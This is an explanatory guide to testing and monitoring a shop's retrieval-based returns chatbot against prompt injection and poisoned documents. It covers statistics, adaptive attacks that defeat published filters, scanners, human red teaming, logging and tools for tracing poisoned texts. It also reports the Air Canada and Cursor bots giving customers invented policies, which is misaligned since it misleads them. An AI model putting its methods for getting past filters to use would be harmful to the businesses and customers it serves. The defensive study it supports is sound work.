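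At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The 3/n bound applies to harmless questions too. If the filters block none of 300 harmless test questions, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1%, or about ten of the shop's 1,000 harmless messages a day.

These bounds assume independent attempts, but the 300 runs might consist of 30 wordings repeated ten times each. If each wording gives the same result every time, the shop has effectively run only 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10%.

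Most cases are somewhere in between. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates the effective number of attempts:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats per wording, and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the bound is roughly 5.5%. It is safer to count the wordings than the runs, because ρ can't be estimated from a test with no successes.

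Repeated attempts at an attack can be far from independent. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US standards agency NIST describes attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using planted text meant to make it do five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, practically all the attacks would have worked at least once. The average would also be 80% if four tasks always worked and one never did, so it can hide large differences in risk. NIST recommends looking at each task's success rate separately, because sending a harmless email does less damage than stealing a user's files.

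For the returns bot, an average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every wording works once in a hundred attempts, or that one wording in a hundred works every time. The second case is much more urgent because anyone who found that wording could post it online.

The upper bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. The formula assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of what attackers will try, but a real attacker looks for attacks that the testers missed.

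### Errors by an automated judge

Reading every reply takes a long time, so many teams use a program to judge whether each attack worked. The program may search the replies for certain words or use a second language model to assess them, and both methods make mistakes.

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) labelled more than 1,000 attack replies by hand to check the judges built into four testing tools. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%. One judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had offered to write unethical content. A judge for the returns bot could make the same mistake with "I'm sorry", which might begin a refusal or an apology followed by an unauthorised refund.

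If a judge detects a share s of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, the reported rate r is:

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge misses 37% of successful attacks, so s = 0.63, and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. If the true success rate is 10%, the reported rate is 10.8%, which is close. But in 300 runs, the judge would miss about 11 successful attacks and wrongly flag about 14 failed ones, so developers reviewing the flagged replies would spend much of their time on failed attacks. If the true rate were 1%, the reported rate would be 5.6%.

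A clean result is also weaker evidence that the chatbot resists injection. If the judge misses 37% of successful attacks, the upper bound on the attack success rate after 300 independent runs with no flags is about 1.6% instead of 1%.

The team can rearrange the formula to correct the reported rate:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

To do this, someone has to estimate s and f by reading a sample of the bot's own replies. The sample must include replies that the judge passed, because those contain any successful injections it missed. Published error rates for another bot are a poor substitute.

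If the judge is weak, an attack program that keeps whatever the judge scores highly may end up with text that gets high scores but does nothing to the bot. The shop doesn't need a model as judge for the 77-day review, since code can search for the number.

### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

A fixed test set contains attacks that somebody wrote before seeing the defence. Developers often use similar examples to build the defence, so it may score well only because it recognises attacks of that kind. A real attacker sees which attempts fail and changes the next one. Researchers call a test adaptive if its attacker also adjusts to failed attempts.

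*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers used several methods, including human attackers and programs that repeatedly rewrote an attack and kept the versions that scored best. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

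The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was largest for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. Attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time when a program could adapt them. Adaptive attacks also got past three commercial or open-source detectors more than 90% of the time, and a fourth 71% of the time. One of the three, PromptGuard, had caught nearly every explicit instruction in planted documents in the tests of CleanBase. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business notes, so a detector couldn't flag them without also flagging many harmless messages.

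Knowing how a defence worked helped attackers, though less than one might expect. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

None of these figures predicts what share of hostile messages would work on the returns bot. The attack program could try many wordings before it found one that worked, so the rates don't apply to single messages. In the detector tests, it also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a visitor to a chat window wouldn't see. Many of the tests involved agents with tools, and none involved a shop's knowledge base. The conclusion that near-zero scores on fixed tests mean little is much more reliable than any one of the percentages.

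Other groups have found the same pattern. Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). In NIST's experiment, attacks written for the specific model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The team measured the attacks on different tasks from those used to develop them, so the increase wasn't just from tuning the attacks to the test tasks.

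At least some developers of newer defences accept the criticism. He, Wang and colleagues, in the summary of a June 2026 paper, blame the collapse partly on defences that recognise particular attack patterns but don't check whether an embedded instruction is relevant to the user's task. They also blame training examples drawn from a handful of handwritten templates. Their diagnosis makes sense, but their own defence needs to be tested in the same way by attackers who didn't build it.

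A different response is to rely less on recognising attacks and more on fixed rules outside the model, like the server check on order 7730. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested such defences against adaptive attacks. It reports a result consistent with fixed rules being harder to beat, but notes that this doesn't establish that they are. The case for server checks still rests more on how they work than on attack statistics.

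A small company can afford a modest adaptive test. It could give a tester the system prompt, the filter rules and a few days, and let the tester see why each attempt failed. AI coding assistants may make this cheaper. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, reports that assistants such as Claude Code could read a defence's code, find its assumptions and write attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates against three defences by up to 50–60%, though the summary doesn't make clear whether that means percent or percentage points.

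If a vendor quotes an attack success rate near zero, the shop should ask who carried out the attacks, whether they knew how the product worked, and how long they spent on them.

### Automated scanners

A scanner sends many attacks to a model and checks the replies. *garak* (2024), the paper that introduced one widely used open-source scanner, describes four kinds of component. Generators connect to the model being tested, probes supply attacks, detectors check the replies, and buffs vary the attacks. The tool is meant for security staff who may know little about machine learning.

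Brokman's group at Fujitsu Research compared garak with Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and Giskard by running about 5,000 attacks on four models. garak had the widest range of ready-made attacks but offered little room to adapt them. PyRIT could hold a conversation over several turns and let testers rewrite both the attacks and the judge's instructions, but it took more skill to use. Giskard could tailor attacks to a written description of the bot. CyberSecEval concentrated on insecure code, so it would be little use to the shop.

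The scanners gave very different scores to the same model. For jailbreaks against GPT-4o, garak reported a 55% success rate, CyberSecEval 48.6%, PyRIT 9% and Giskard 7.8%. The scanners used different attacks and different judges, so their scores can't be compared with each other. A company can still use the same version of a single scanner to check whether a change made its bot better or worse.

Brokman and colleagues concluded that PyRIT had the most reliable judge, but several of the error figures in their table look wrong. For example, they give an error of 0.1% for a group of 41 attacks, when a single mistake would be 2.4%. Some of these numbers may be fractions printed as percentages. If so, PyRIT's lead over Giskard is doubtful. All four tools have probably changed since late 2024, so the ranking is a poor basis for choosing one now.

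The comparison mentions promptfoo only briefly, as a tool for finding flaws during development and for later monitoring, and doesn't measure its accuracy. A shop considering promptfoo would have to run it on bots with known faults and count how many it finds.

Scanners can repeat thousands of known attacks overnight, including after every update. By default they look for general misbehaviour, so they won't flag 90 days as the wrong returns period unless somebody adds a check for it.

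### Human testers and bug bounties

Human testers can work out what would hurt a particular business. Kroll describes an online pharmacy whose bot answered from drug information sheets and had a filter in front of the model. Kroll's testers got past the filter and made the bot give inaccurate drug information. A general scanner might have missed the problem because the answer was polite and included references. Kroll is a vendor that selected this case from more than 100 assessments in 2025, and it doesn't say how often its testers found nothing serious.

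*The Attacker Moves Second* compared human attackers with an automated search on a subset of the defences it studied. The humans succeeded in every case and the search in 69%, which suggests that passing automated tests isn't enough. The human result combines all participants' attempts, though, so one hired tester might not do better than a program.

Ordinary security testing also provides some evidence. *DEF CON 33*, Bozdemir's notes on a 2025 security conference, summarises a study in which AI agents and people searched a large university network for flaws. The agents found their first exploitable flaw in 18 minutes, while the people took 45. But the agents missed some flaws that experienced testers spotted, including a web page that would run a script from a user's profile. Agents have improved since 2025, so they may miss fewer such flaws now. Bozdemir works for HackerOne, which sells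 AI security testing.

Bozdemir also reports on a talk by researchers at Georgetown and Stanford, who listed the choices that shape red teaming, the usual name for simulated attacks. These include the testers' skill, time and access, the version of the system, and the definition of success. Two teams that make different choices can produce results that can't be compared. A company that hires testers should get these choices in writing, along with the number of attempts.

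Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report, bring in people with more varied ideas than a small team is likely to have. Microsoft, for example, paid $8,000 for Zenity's attack on the customer service agent. But outsiders don't report their failed attempts, so the shop can't calculate an attack success rate, and a month without reports may just mean that nobody was testing the chatbot.

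There is little published evidence on what bounties find in support bots, and the closest evidence comes from competitions. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Some models resisted attacks far better than others, but more capable models weren't always more secure.

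Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. A shop that wants a small test set should therefore collect attacks that have worked on the more resistant models. It should run any bounty on a test copy of the bot with invented customers, and give participants permission to try reading other people's chats. The Eurostar testers did not have that permission.

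### What OWASP and NIST recommend

The *AI Testing Guide* is one of several overlapping guides from OWASP. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP's guide lists 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. They include separate tests for direct and indirect injection, for false answers and for people relying too heavily on the AI. A company that rents its model can leave some tests to the provider, such as the one for theft of a model during development.

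In the prompt injection entry of its list of risks, OWASP recommends regular penetration tests that treat the model as an untrusted user. The tester assumes that an attacker already controls the model's output, then checks what the server allows.

The AI Exchange guide is the most useful of the three for planning a test. It recommends that teams report success rates instead of a single pass or fail, and state which document sources they didn't test. The team then weighs how harmful and how likely each attack is. It should assume that attackers already know any attack that a visitor could type. Rare results still count if they would cause serious damage. An operator may accept a successful attack if an alert would bring in staff soon enough to limit the harm, which requires somebody to be on duty.

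The guide is less demanding about adaptive attacks. It recommends testing automatic variations, such as synonyms and different encodings, and letting the results have only a limited effect on the estimated risk. That is reasonable for judging how much effort a known attack takes, but it doesn't test what happens when an attacker studies a filter and designs an attack to beat it. The shop should therefore add its own adaptive test.

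NIST puts more weight on adaptation. It advises continually improving shared test sets, writing new attacks for each system, reporting results by task, and allowing for repeated attempts. This advice comes from a technical blog post about agents, not a formal standard. MeriTalk reported in January 2026 that the same NIST centre was asking industry how to measure the security of AI agents, so it was still preparing its guidelines then.

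### What tests of the model miss

A broken access check can go unnoticed when the model refuses to reveal the data it receives. Suppose customer 1182 asks for order 7730, the server wrongly sends that order to the model, and the model refuses to reveal it. The chat looks fine, but the model has already received private data it shouldn't have, and a differently worded request might get it to reveal that data.

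Testers can check for this fault without involving the model. One test requests order 7730 directly from the lookup function, using customer 1182's session. Another searches the index with different users' logins and compares the results with what each user is allowed to see. OWASP AI Exchange counts any unauthorised chunk in the results as a failure, even if the model never uses it. A similar test of Meta's reset function, using an email address that didn't match the account, would have shown that the function didn't check for a match.

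A launch test also covers only the documents that exist that day. The returns bot may pass with its original 2,000 chunks and fail a week later, after a customer posts a new review or an employee uploads next month's policy too early. Rerunning the tests after each change helps, but only for the questions they include. In their survey, Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack studies targeted a range of future questions or records, but only one of 15 evaluation studies centred on such attacks. Published test sets therefore probably miss some attacks that researchers already know about.

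Finally, the bot runs on a website and can have the usual website flaws. The chat window may run code that the model writes. The software that reads uploaded PDF files may have a security hole, or the server may accept a forged conversation, as Eurostar's did. Kroll's testers found that a health insurance app could generate a guide containing malicious code, which might have let an attacker steal health data. A scanner that reads only the model's text cannot detect what a browser will do with it.

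These tests need people who understand web security and search systems as well as language models. OWASP AI Exchange notes that many failures in RAG systems come from faulty configuration, such as access rules that aren't copied to the search index, and that testing with prompts alone won't find these failures. For the returns bot, running an ordinary web security test might be a better use of the last week before launch than sending another thousand attack messages.

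## Logging and detection after launch

Staff can find out why a chatbot gave a wrong answer only if the software saved what the model received and wrote at the time. Suppose a customer complains that the returns bot told her she had 90 days to send back worn boots. Since that chat, an employee may have edited the returns policy, the provider may have updated the model, and the reviewer may have deleted the review that caused the answer. If staff ask the bot the same question now, it may well answer correctly.

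### The record of one turn

Cui and Liu (2026) explain in *Needle-in-RAG* that to replay an answer, an investigator needs the search results with their identifiers, the exact chunks that went into the model's input, the position of each chunk in that input, and the complete input and reply. The search results alone aren't enough, because the software may drop some of them to save space.

Ahmed and colleagues log less than this. Their entries record the session, the filter layer, the rule that fired, what the filter did and the time, and their pseudocode also saves the model's reply. A team could count alerts from these entries but couldn't explain a 90-day answer without the retrieved chunks. The pseudocode has no logging step before it rejects a blocked message, so a developer who copied it literally could lose the record of the most obvious attacks.

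A fuller record for the returns bot might look like this, assuming that the shop still searches reviews and policies together:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Session, turn and time | Session 58213, turn 3, 6 October 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Customer | Logged in, code C-4471 in place of a name |
| Message as typed | "I've worn these boots once. Can I still return them?" |
| Message after input screening | Unchanged |
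| Chunks sent to the model | Returns policy, chunk 3, version 12, score 0.82; boot review 207, chunk 1, version 1, score 0.80; boot warranty, chunk 2, version 4, score 0.79 |
| Next search result, not sent | Returns policy, chunk 5, version 12, score 0.74 |
| Complete model input | Saved copy, 900 words |
| Versions | System prompt 31, filter rules 18, index of 5 October, dated names and settings of both models |
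| Filter results | Input score 0.04, passed; chunk scan, passed; reply audit, passed |
| Actions | None requested |
| Reply from the model | "Yes, you have 90 days to return them, even if you've worn them." |
| Reply as displayed | Same text, no links |
| Reason for handover | No handover |

If chunk 5 of the policy excludes worn goods, this record shows that the review pushed it out of the top three. An investigator who saw only the three chunks sent to the model might not notice that a rule was missing.

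The record has separate rows for the message as typed and as screened because a filter may remove part of it before the model reads it. The reply also needs two rows, since it may be filtered before the customer sees it.

The chunks take up too little disk space to justify leaving them out of the log. At 900 words, one model input is about 5 kilobytes, so 100,000 sessions of four turns each would need about 2 gigabytes. The shop could instead save only version numbers and look up the text later, but then whoever cleans up a poisoned document must keep its old versions.

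### Alerts on one session and across all customers

Nobody can read every record, so Ahmed and colleagues propose two automatic alerts. The first goes off when the filters act more than a set number of times within the last few turns of one session, which suggests somebody is trying one wording after another. The operator chooses both the limit and the number of turns.

Suppose the shop sets the limit at more than three flags in ten messages. If the filters wrongly flag 4.8% of harmless messages, each independently of the others, an ordinary ten-message session has about a 39% chance of at least one flag but only about a 0.09% chance of more than three. Real flags aren't independent, because a customer whose phrasing triggers the filters once will probably trigger them again, so the true chance of more than three flags will be higher.

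An attacker can avoid this alert by starting a new session after each flag. The shop can link sessions by account or network address, but a whole office may share one address, so slowing requests from a suspicious address is safer than blocking it.

The second alert compares the share of flagged sessions across all customers with the usual share. Ahmed and colleagues use a z-test with p < 0.01, which means that chance alone would produce such a large rise less than 1% of the time. If p₀ is the usual share, p is today's share and n is the number of sessions today:

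z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Suppose a larger retailer's bot handles 3,000 sessions a day, and over the past four weeks the filters flagged 5% of sessions. The retailer would expect about 150 flagged sessions today but finds 186, or 6.2%:

z = (0.062 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95 / 3,000) ≈ 3.0

For a rise, p < 0.01 means a z above 2.33, so the alert goes off. It would have gone off at 178 flagged sessions. The formula treats the 5% as exact, but it is an estimate from 84,000 sessions. Allowing for that lowers z only to 2.95.

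Even if nothing changes, a daily test at this level will produce three or four false alarms a year, and an hourly test will produce nearly 90. Real traffic also varies more than the formula assumes. A sale, a product recall or a stricter filter can raise the share of flagged sessions, so the retailer should compare similar days and start a new baseline whenever it changes the filters.

The alert will miss small attacks because it triggers only when a day has about 28 more flagged sessions than usual. It will also miss many planted documents, because Ahmed and colleagues count flags from input screening and the reply audit but not from the scan of retrieved chunks. A review that the scan caught in 40 sessions might therefore add nothing to the total. Counting flags for each chunk separately would fix this and show staff which document to check.

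The same test can detect blocker documents. In the earlier example, the number of worn-footwear questions sent to staff rose from ten a day to all 60, which gives a z of about 17. But a shop that tests 50 subjects a day at the 1% level will get a false alarm every other day on average, so it needs a stricter threshold for each subject.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 100 attacks occur in 100,000 of the retailer's sessions, which is slightly more than a month's traffic. Ahmed and colleagues' three-layer filters had a reported detection rate of 88.7% and a false positive rate of 4.8%. If those rates applied to whole sessions, the results would be:

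| Session | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,795 | 95,105 | 99,900 |
| Total | 4,884 | 95,116 | 100,000 |

Only 89 of the 4,884 alerts are real, or 1.8%. In general, if a is the share of sessions that contain an attack, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate:

share of alerts that are real = d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

Even if the filters caught all 100 attacks, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 2.0%. For half the alerts to be real, the retailer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.09%, roughly a fiftieth of the reported figure.

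The share of alerts that are real could easily be lower than 1.8%, because Ahmed and colleagues counted false positives per message, not per session. At a rate of 4.8% per message, a session of four harmless messages has about an 18% chance of at least one flag. That would mean about 17,900 false alerts, and only about 0.5% of all alerts would be real.

The 88.7% is also misleading for alerts, because Ahmed and colleagues define detection as 100% minus the attack success rate. By that definition, the bot with no filters "detected" 28.6% of attacks, but those attacks failed on their own and would have left no alert. If the filters flagged only attacks that would otherwise have worked, at most 60 of the 100 would produce an alert.

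### Grouping, severity and sampling

Reading 4,884 alerts at three minutes each would take about 244 hours, so the retailer has to decide which to read first. There is little published evidence on how best to prioritize alerts for support bots. The numbers below are only illustrations.

Grouping puts alerts with the same apparent cause together. If 1,200 alerts come from customers who wrote some version of "ignore my last message", an employee can read a few dozen and decide about the rest together. If forty alerts are about the same review, staff have only one document to check. An attacker's message can end up in a large group of harmless ones, so staff should read a few from every group, including groups they have already dismissed.

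Severity depends on what the bot or server did, not on how suspicious the message looked. A reply that gives a returns period missing from the policy and a request for another customer's order should both go near the top of the list, while a message that asked for a poem can wait. Suppose 60% of the real alerts but only 2% of the false ones involve such a serious event. The urgent list would then contain about 53 real alerts and 96 false ones, so more than a third would be real. The other 36 detected attacks would remain among some 4,700 low-priority alerts.

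Random sampling lets staff look for problems the filters missed, but it is much better at finding common mistakes than rare attacks. If 1% of replies misquote the policy, a sample of 500 unflagged sessions with one reply each should contain about five mistakes. With only 11 attacks in 95,116 unflagged sessions, the same sample would probably contain none.

Reviewed alerts can also improve the filter. Ahmed and colleagues propose retraining their input classifier every month on confirmed attacks and confirmed false positives. A monthly schedule gives an attacker up to a month to reuse a wording that works. The training data would also come mostly from messages the system already flagged, so missed attacks that staff find through complaints or sampling are especially valuable training examples.

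### From a wrong answer to the document behind it

With records like the sample above, the shop can investigate the 90-day answer in eight steps:

1. **Check the complaint.** An employee compares the reply with the policy in force that day. If the reply was correct, nobody should remove anything.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** The employee copies the record and the saved model input to a place where routine deletion won't reach them.
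3. **Find the suspect.** Boot review 207 mentions 90 days and the other two chunks don't. If no chunk mentioned 90 days, the employee would look at the earlier conversation and the system prompt, then consider a mistake by the model.
4. **Stop the harm.** The shop removes the review from the live search but keeps a copy. If the investigation clears the review, staff can put it back.
5. **Replay the answer.** The employee runs the saved input ten times with the review and ten times without it, using the same model version. If the 90-day answer appears nine times with the review and never without it, the review almost certainly caused it.
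6. **Look for more.** The employee checks the next few search results, other posts by the same account, and any other chunk that gives a 90-day period.
7. **Clean up.** Staff delete the review from the website as well as the index, because the next indexing run would otherwise bring it back. They also clear stored answers and ask the original question again.
8. **Find the other customers.** A search of the log returns every turn in which the model received chunk 1 of review 207.

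The replay has to use the saved input. Cui and Liu point out that changing a document can also change what the search returns, so a new search might give a correct answer for some other reason.

Suppose the last step finds 212 sessions, and the bot promised 90 days in 131 of them. The shop should contact those 131 customers, but the list may be incomplete. The bot's promise stays in the conversation and can influence later turns that don't retrieve the review. Another review may also contain the same false statement. Staff should also search all the saved replies for "90 days" and its variants, whichever chunks the bot retrieved.

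### Tools that trace poisoned answers

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a tool that automates parts of this investigation. It starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the top k texts and uses a language model to judge whether each one would lead to the reported answer. It sets aside those that would, then searches again until it has k texts classified as harmless. Then it runs the original question again. If the wrong answer persists, the tool attributes the error to the bot's model rather than to poisoning.

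In tests of three attacks on three question sets, with 50 wrong answers in each combination, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones.

Many of the same researchers later built another tool, RAGOrigin. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out that some planted texts may rank just below the top k texts passed to the model. If staff delete only the planted texts that reached the model, the others can move up and produce the same answer.

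RAGOrigin therefore works down the search results in groups of k and runs the question with each group. It stops once half of the groups tried have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. With k = 3, if results 1 to 3 give the 90-day answer and results 4 to 6 don't, the tool stops and examines those six chunks. If results 4 to 6 also give the 90-day answer, it continues to results 7 to 9.

It then gives each text u a responsibility score, which is the average of three measures:

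RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the text's similarity to the question in the search. SC measures how well the text helps a second language model predict the question. GC measures how likely that model is to produce the wrong answer when given the text. The tool puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. It then divides the texts into two clusters by average score and treats the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

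In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. A case took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees.

In the same tests, RAGForensics did poorly against four attacks that make a bot refuse to answer. On two of the five question sets, it missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts. Across all five, the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after the researchers removed everything RAGForensics had flagged. The researchers attribute this to instructions in the planted texts, which misled the model judging them. When they instead removed what RAGOrigin had flagged, the attacks never succeeded.

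Cui and Liu's tool, RAGCharacter, looks for the harmful words inside a chunk. It hides a chunk, then single sentences, then shorter phrases, and regenerates the answer each time to see what changes. This would be useful if one of the shop's chunks mixed a product description with a customer's false claim, because staff could delete the claim and keep the description.

The F1 score measures the tool's accuracy, and is 1 if the tool marks exactly the planted characters and 0 if it marks none of them. Average scores for five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, where the search results contained more competing material. One of the six models, gpt-5-mini, declined to answer in 88% to 97% of the poisoned cases, so it produced few wrong answers to trace. A shop with a similarly cautious model should investigate unexpected refusals as well as wrong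 answers.

These numbers are encouraging, but the tests were easier than a real investigation would be. The tests of both earlier tools used five planted texts per question by default, and every case was a successful attack that the researchers had set up. The shop would also have to deal with honest mistakes, outdated pages and complaints about correct answers.

False complaints are a particular danger because RAGForensics looks for text that leads to the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true. If someone reported the correct 14-day rule as an error, the tool could flag the real policy page. All three papers assume that users report honestly. RAGOrigin has a related problem because it divides texts into two groups, and the suspicious group will almost always contain something, even if the model made the mistake by itself. An employee should check the policy first and approve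 every deletion.

It is also unclear how well the tools would trace ToxicRAG documents, which present a false answer as a recent change. Lu and colleagues mention RAGForensics and RAGOrigin but leave testing them to future work. RAGForensics might work well, since it missed at most 4.7% of planted texts when attackers added the correct answer to disguise them. But a ToxicRAG document also explains why the correct answer no longer applies, which could make it harder to recognise.

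### What the logs miss

A false policy statement can pass every filter and look normal in the log. The customer is unlikely to complain at first, because a 90-day return window is better for her than a 14-day one. She learns of the error only when the warehouse rejects her boots, perhaps two months later. If the reply audit doesn't compare numbers with the policy, the log may contain hundreds of such promises that triggered no alert.

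The harm often happens outside the chat, such as when a parcel goes to the wrong address or a customer phones to complain about something "your website" told her. The shop can trace these events back to a chat by attaching the chat's session number to any refund, address change or return that follows, and by having phone staff ask whether the customer used the bot. Staff may then notice a bad answer through a rise in rejected returns before the filters catch it.

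Attackers can also bypass the bot and send requests straight to the order server. The chat log won't show these requests, so the server needs its own log with the same session numbers. A request from a stolen account may look ordinary in both logs.

Investigators cannot recover a field that the software never saved, so the shop can check for gaps before launch by asking an employee to rebuild the model's input from one test record. If her version differs from what the model received, the record is missing something. The shop should also decide what happens when logging fails. A bot that only answers general questions could continue for a while, but one that changes accounts should stop making changes until logging works again.

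### Personal data, retention and access

A log detailed enough to explain every answer also contains a lot of private information. Customers type their names and addresses, and may mention an illness to explain a late return. If the server mistakenly gives the model another customer's order, the log will contain that order too.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. It doesn't set a number of days for chat logs, so the shop has to choose and justify its own limit, and should check that limit against its regulator's current guidance.

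A short limit protects customers, but it can make it impossible to find the people who received a bad answer. If the shop deletes everything after 30 days and discovers a planted review after six months, it can trace only the last month's victims. One compromise is to keep different fields for different periods:

| Data | Possible limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full messages, model inputs and replies | 60 days | Covers the 14-day returns period, the return journey and most complaints |
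| Chunk and version numbers, returns periods and sums promised, filter results, customer code | 12 months | Lets staff find everyone who received a bad answer |
| Records in an open investigation | Until the case closes | Preserves the evidence |

These limits are examples, not legal advice. The customer code in the second row is still personal data under the GDPR because the shop can connect it to a name. The shop should store the list that links codes to names separately and let very few people open it.

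Software can remove card numbers and addresses before it saves a message, though this can destroy evidence. If it replaces every order number with the same word, nobody can see that a customer asked for somebody else's order. Replacing each order number with its own consistent code hides the number but still lets reviewers tell orders apart.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend an append-only log, in which nobody can change old entries. This stops intruders from altering the log to hide what they did, but it makes deletion harder when a retention limit expires or a customer is entitled to erasure. The shop could encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be erased, leaving the entries in place but unreadable.

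Most staff who review alerts need only the redacted text. The shop could require a second person's approval before anyone opens a full record, and log who opened it and why. It should also find out what its model provider and any monitoring company keep, because deleting the shop's own copy won't delete theirs.

The log can carry an attack because it contains text that outsiders wrote. The log viewer should show everything as plain text, and any AI assistant that summarises alerts for staff should not be able to change accounts or send messages.

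## When the bot should hand over to a person

A wrong answer in the log doesn't always have an attacker behind it. The returns bot can fail in four ordinary ways:

- The documents don't cover the question. A customer asks how to return boots that she received as a gift, with no order number.
- Two documents disagree. The returns page gives 14 days and a product page gives 30.
- An article is out of date, like the terms of an expired winter promotion.
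- The model invents a rule that appears in no document.

An employee could sort out any of these, but only if the customer reaches one. In two well-known cases, companies missed that chance.

### Air Canada's two answers

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

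Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link. Moffatt claimed 880 Canadian dollars at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which issued its decision as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this.

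Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

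He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages look $20 too low because the decision contains two $10 addition errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. Its own fare figures give damages of $670.88.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the reply may have been fixed text that an employee wrote and nobody updated. But people often cite this case as an example of hallucination, in which a language model invents a false statement. For example, a security executive quoted in *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) lists it among hallucinations.

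The case also leaves open whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but didn't supply the relevant part, so Rivers rejected that defence. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision.

If the returns bot's reply contradicts the policy, a link to the policy doesn't make up for it. Talking to a person may not help either if nobody raises the mistake. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the chat to ask how big the discount was, and an employee said each flight would cost about $380. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned applying for the discount after the trip.

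### Cursor's invented rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool from Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from a bot called "Sam", citing a rule that did not exist. According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor allowed one device per subscription "as a core security feature".

The story spread among developers, and Goldman mentions reports of users cancelling, though nobody has published a number. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes Reddit posts by Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, who wrote "We have no such policy" and blamed a "front-line AI support bot." He said the company had recently changed its login security and was checking whether the change had caused the logouts. He later said the company now labelled AI replies and had refunded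 the user.

No help article can explain a bug that the company hasn't noticed yet. The bot should have replied that support didn't know the cause and would ask an engineer. A single email might not have revealed the bug, but a sudden group of questions about the same new symptom would have been a strong sign of one. It isn't publicly known whether the bot searched any documents before it answered.

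### What can trigger a handover

Software can use several signals to decide when to bring in a person. All of them make mistakes in both directions.

| Trigger | What the software measures | Example of a needless handover | Example of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | A button press, or words such as "agent" | A question about a cleaning agent for leather | "Can someone ring me?" |
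| Reserved topic | Keywords or a topic classifier | "These boots are killing me" | "The heel snapped on the stairs and I've been off work since" |
| Weak retrieval | The highest similarity score | A badly spelled question that the policy answers | An expired promotion that matches the question well |
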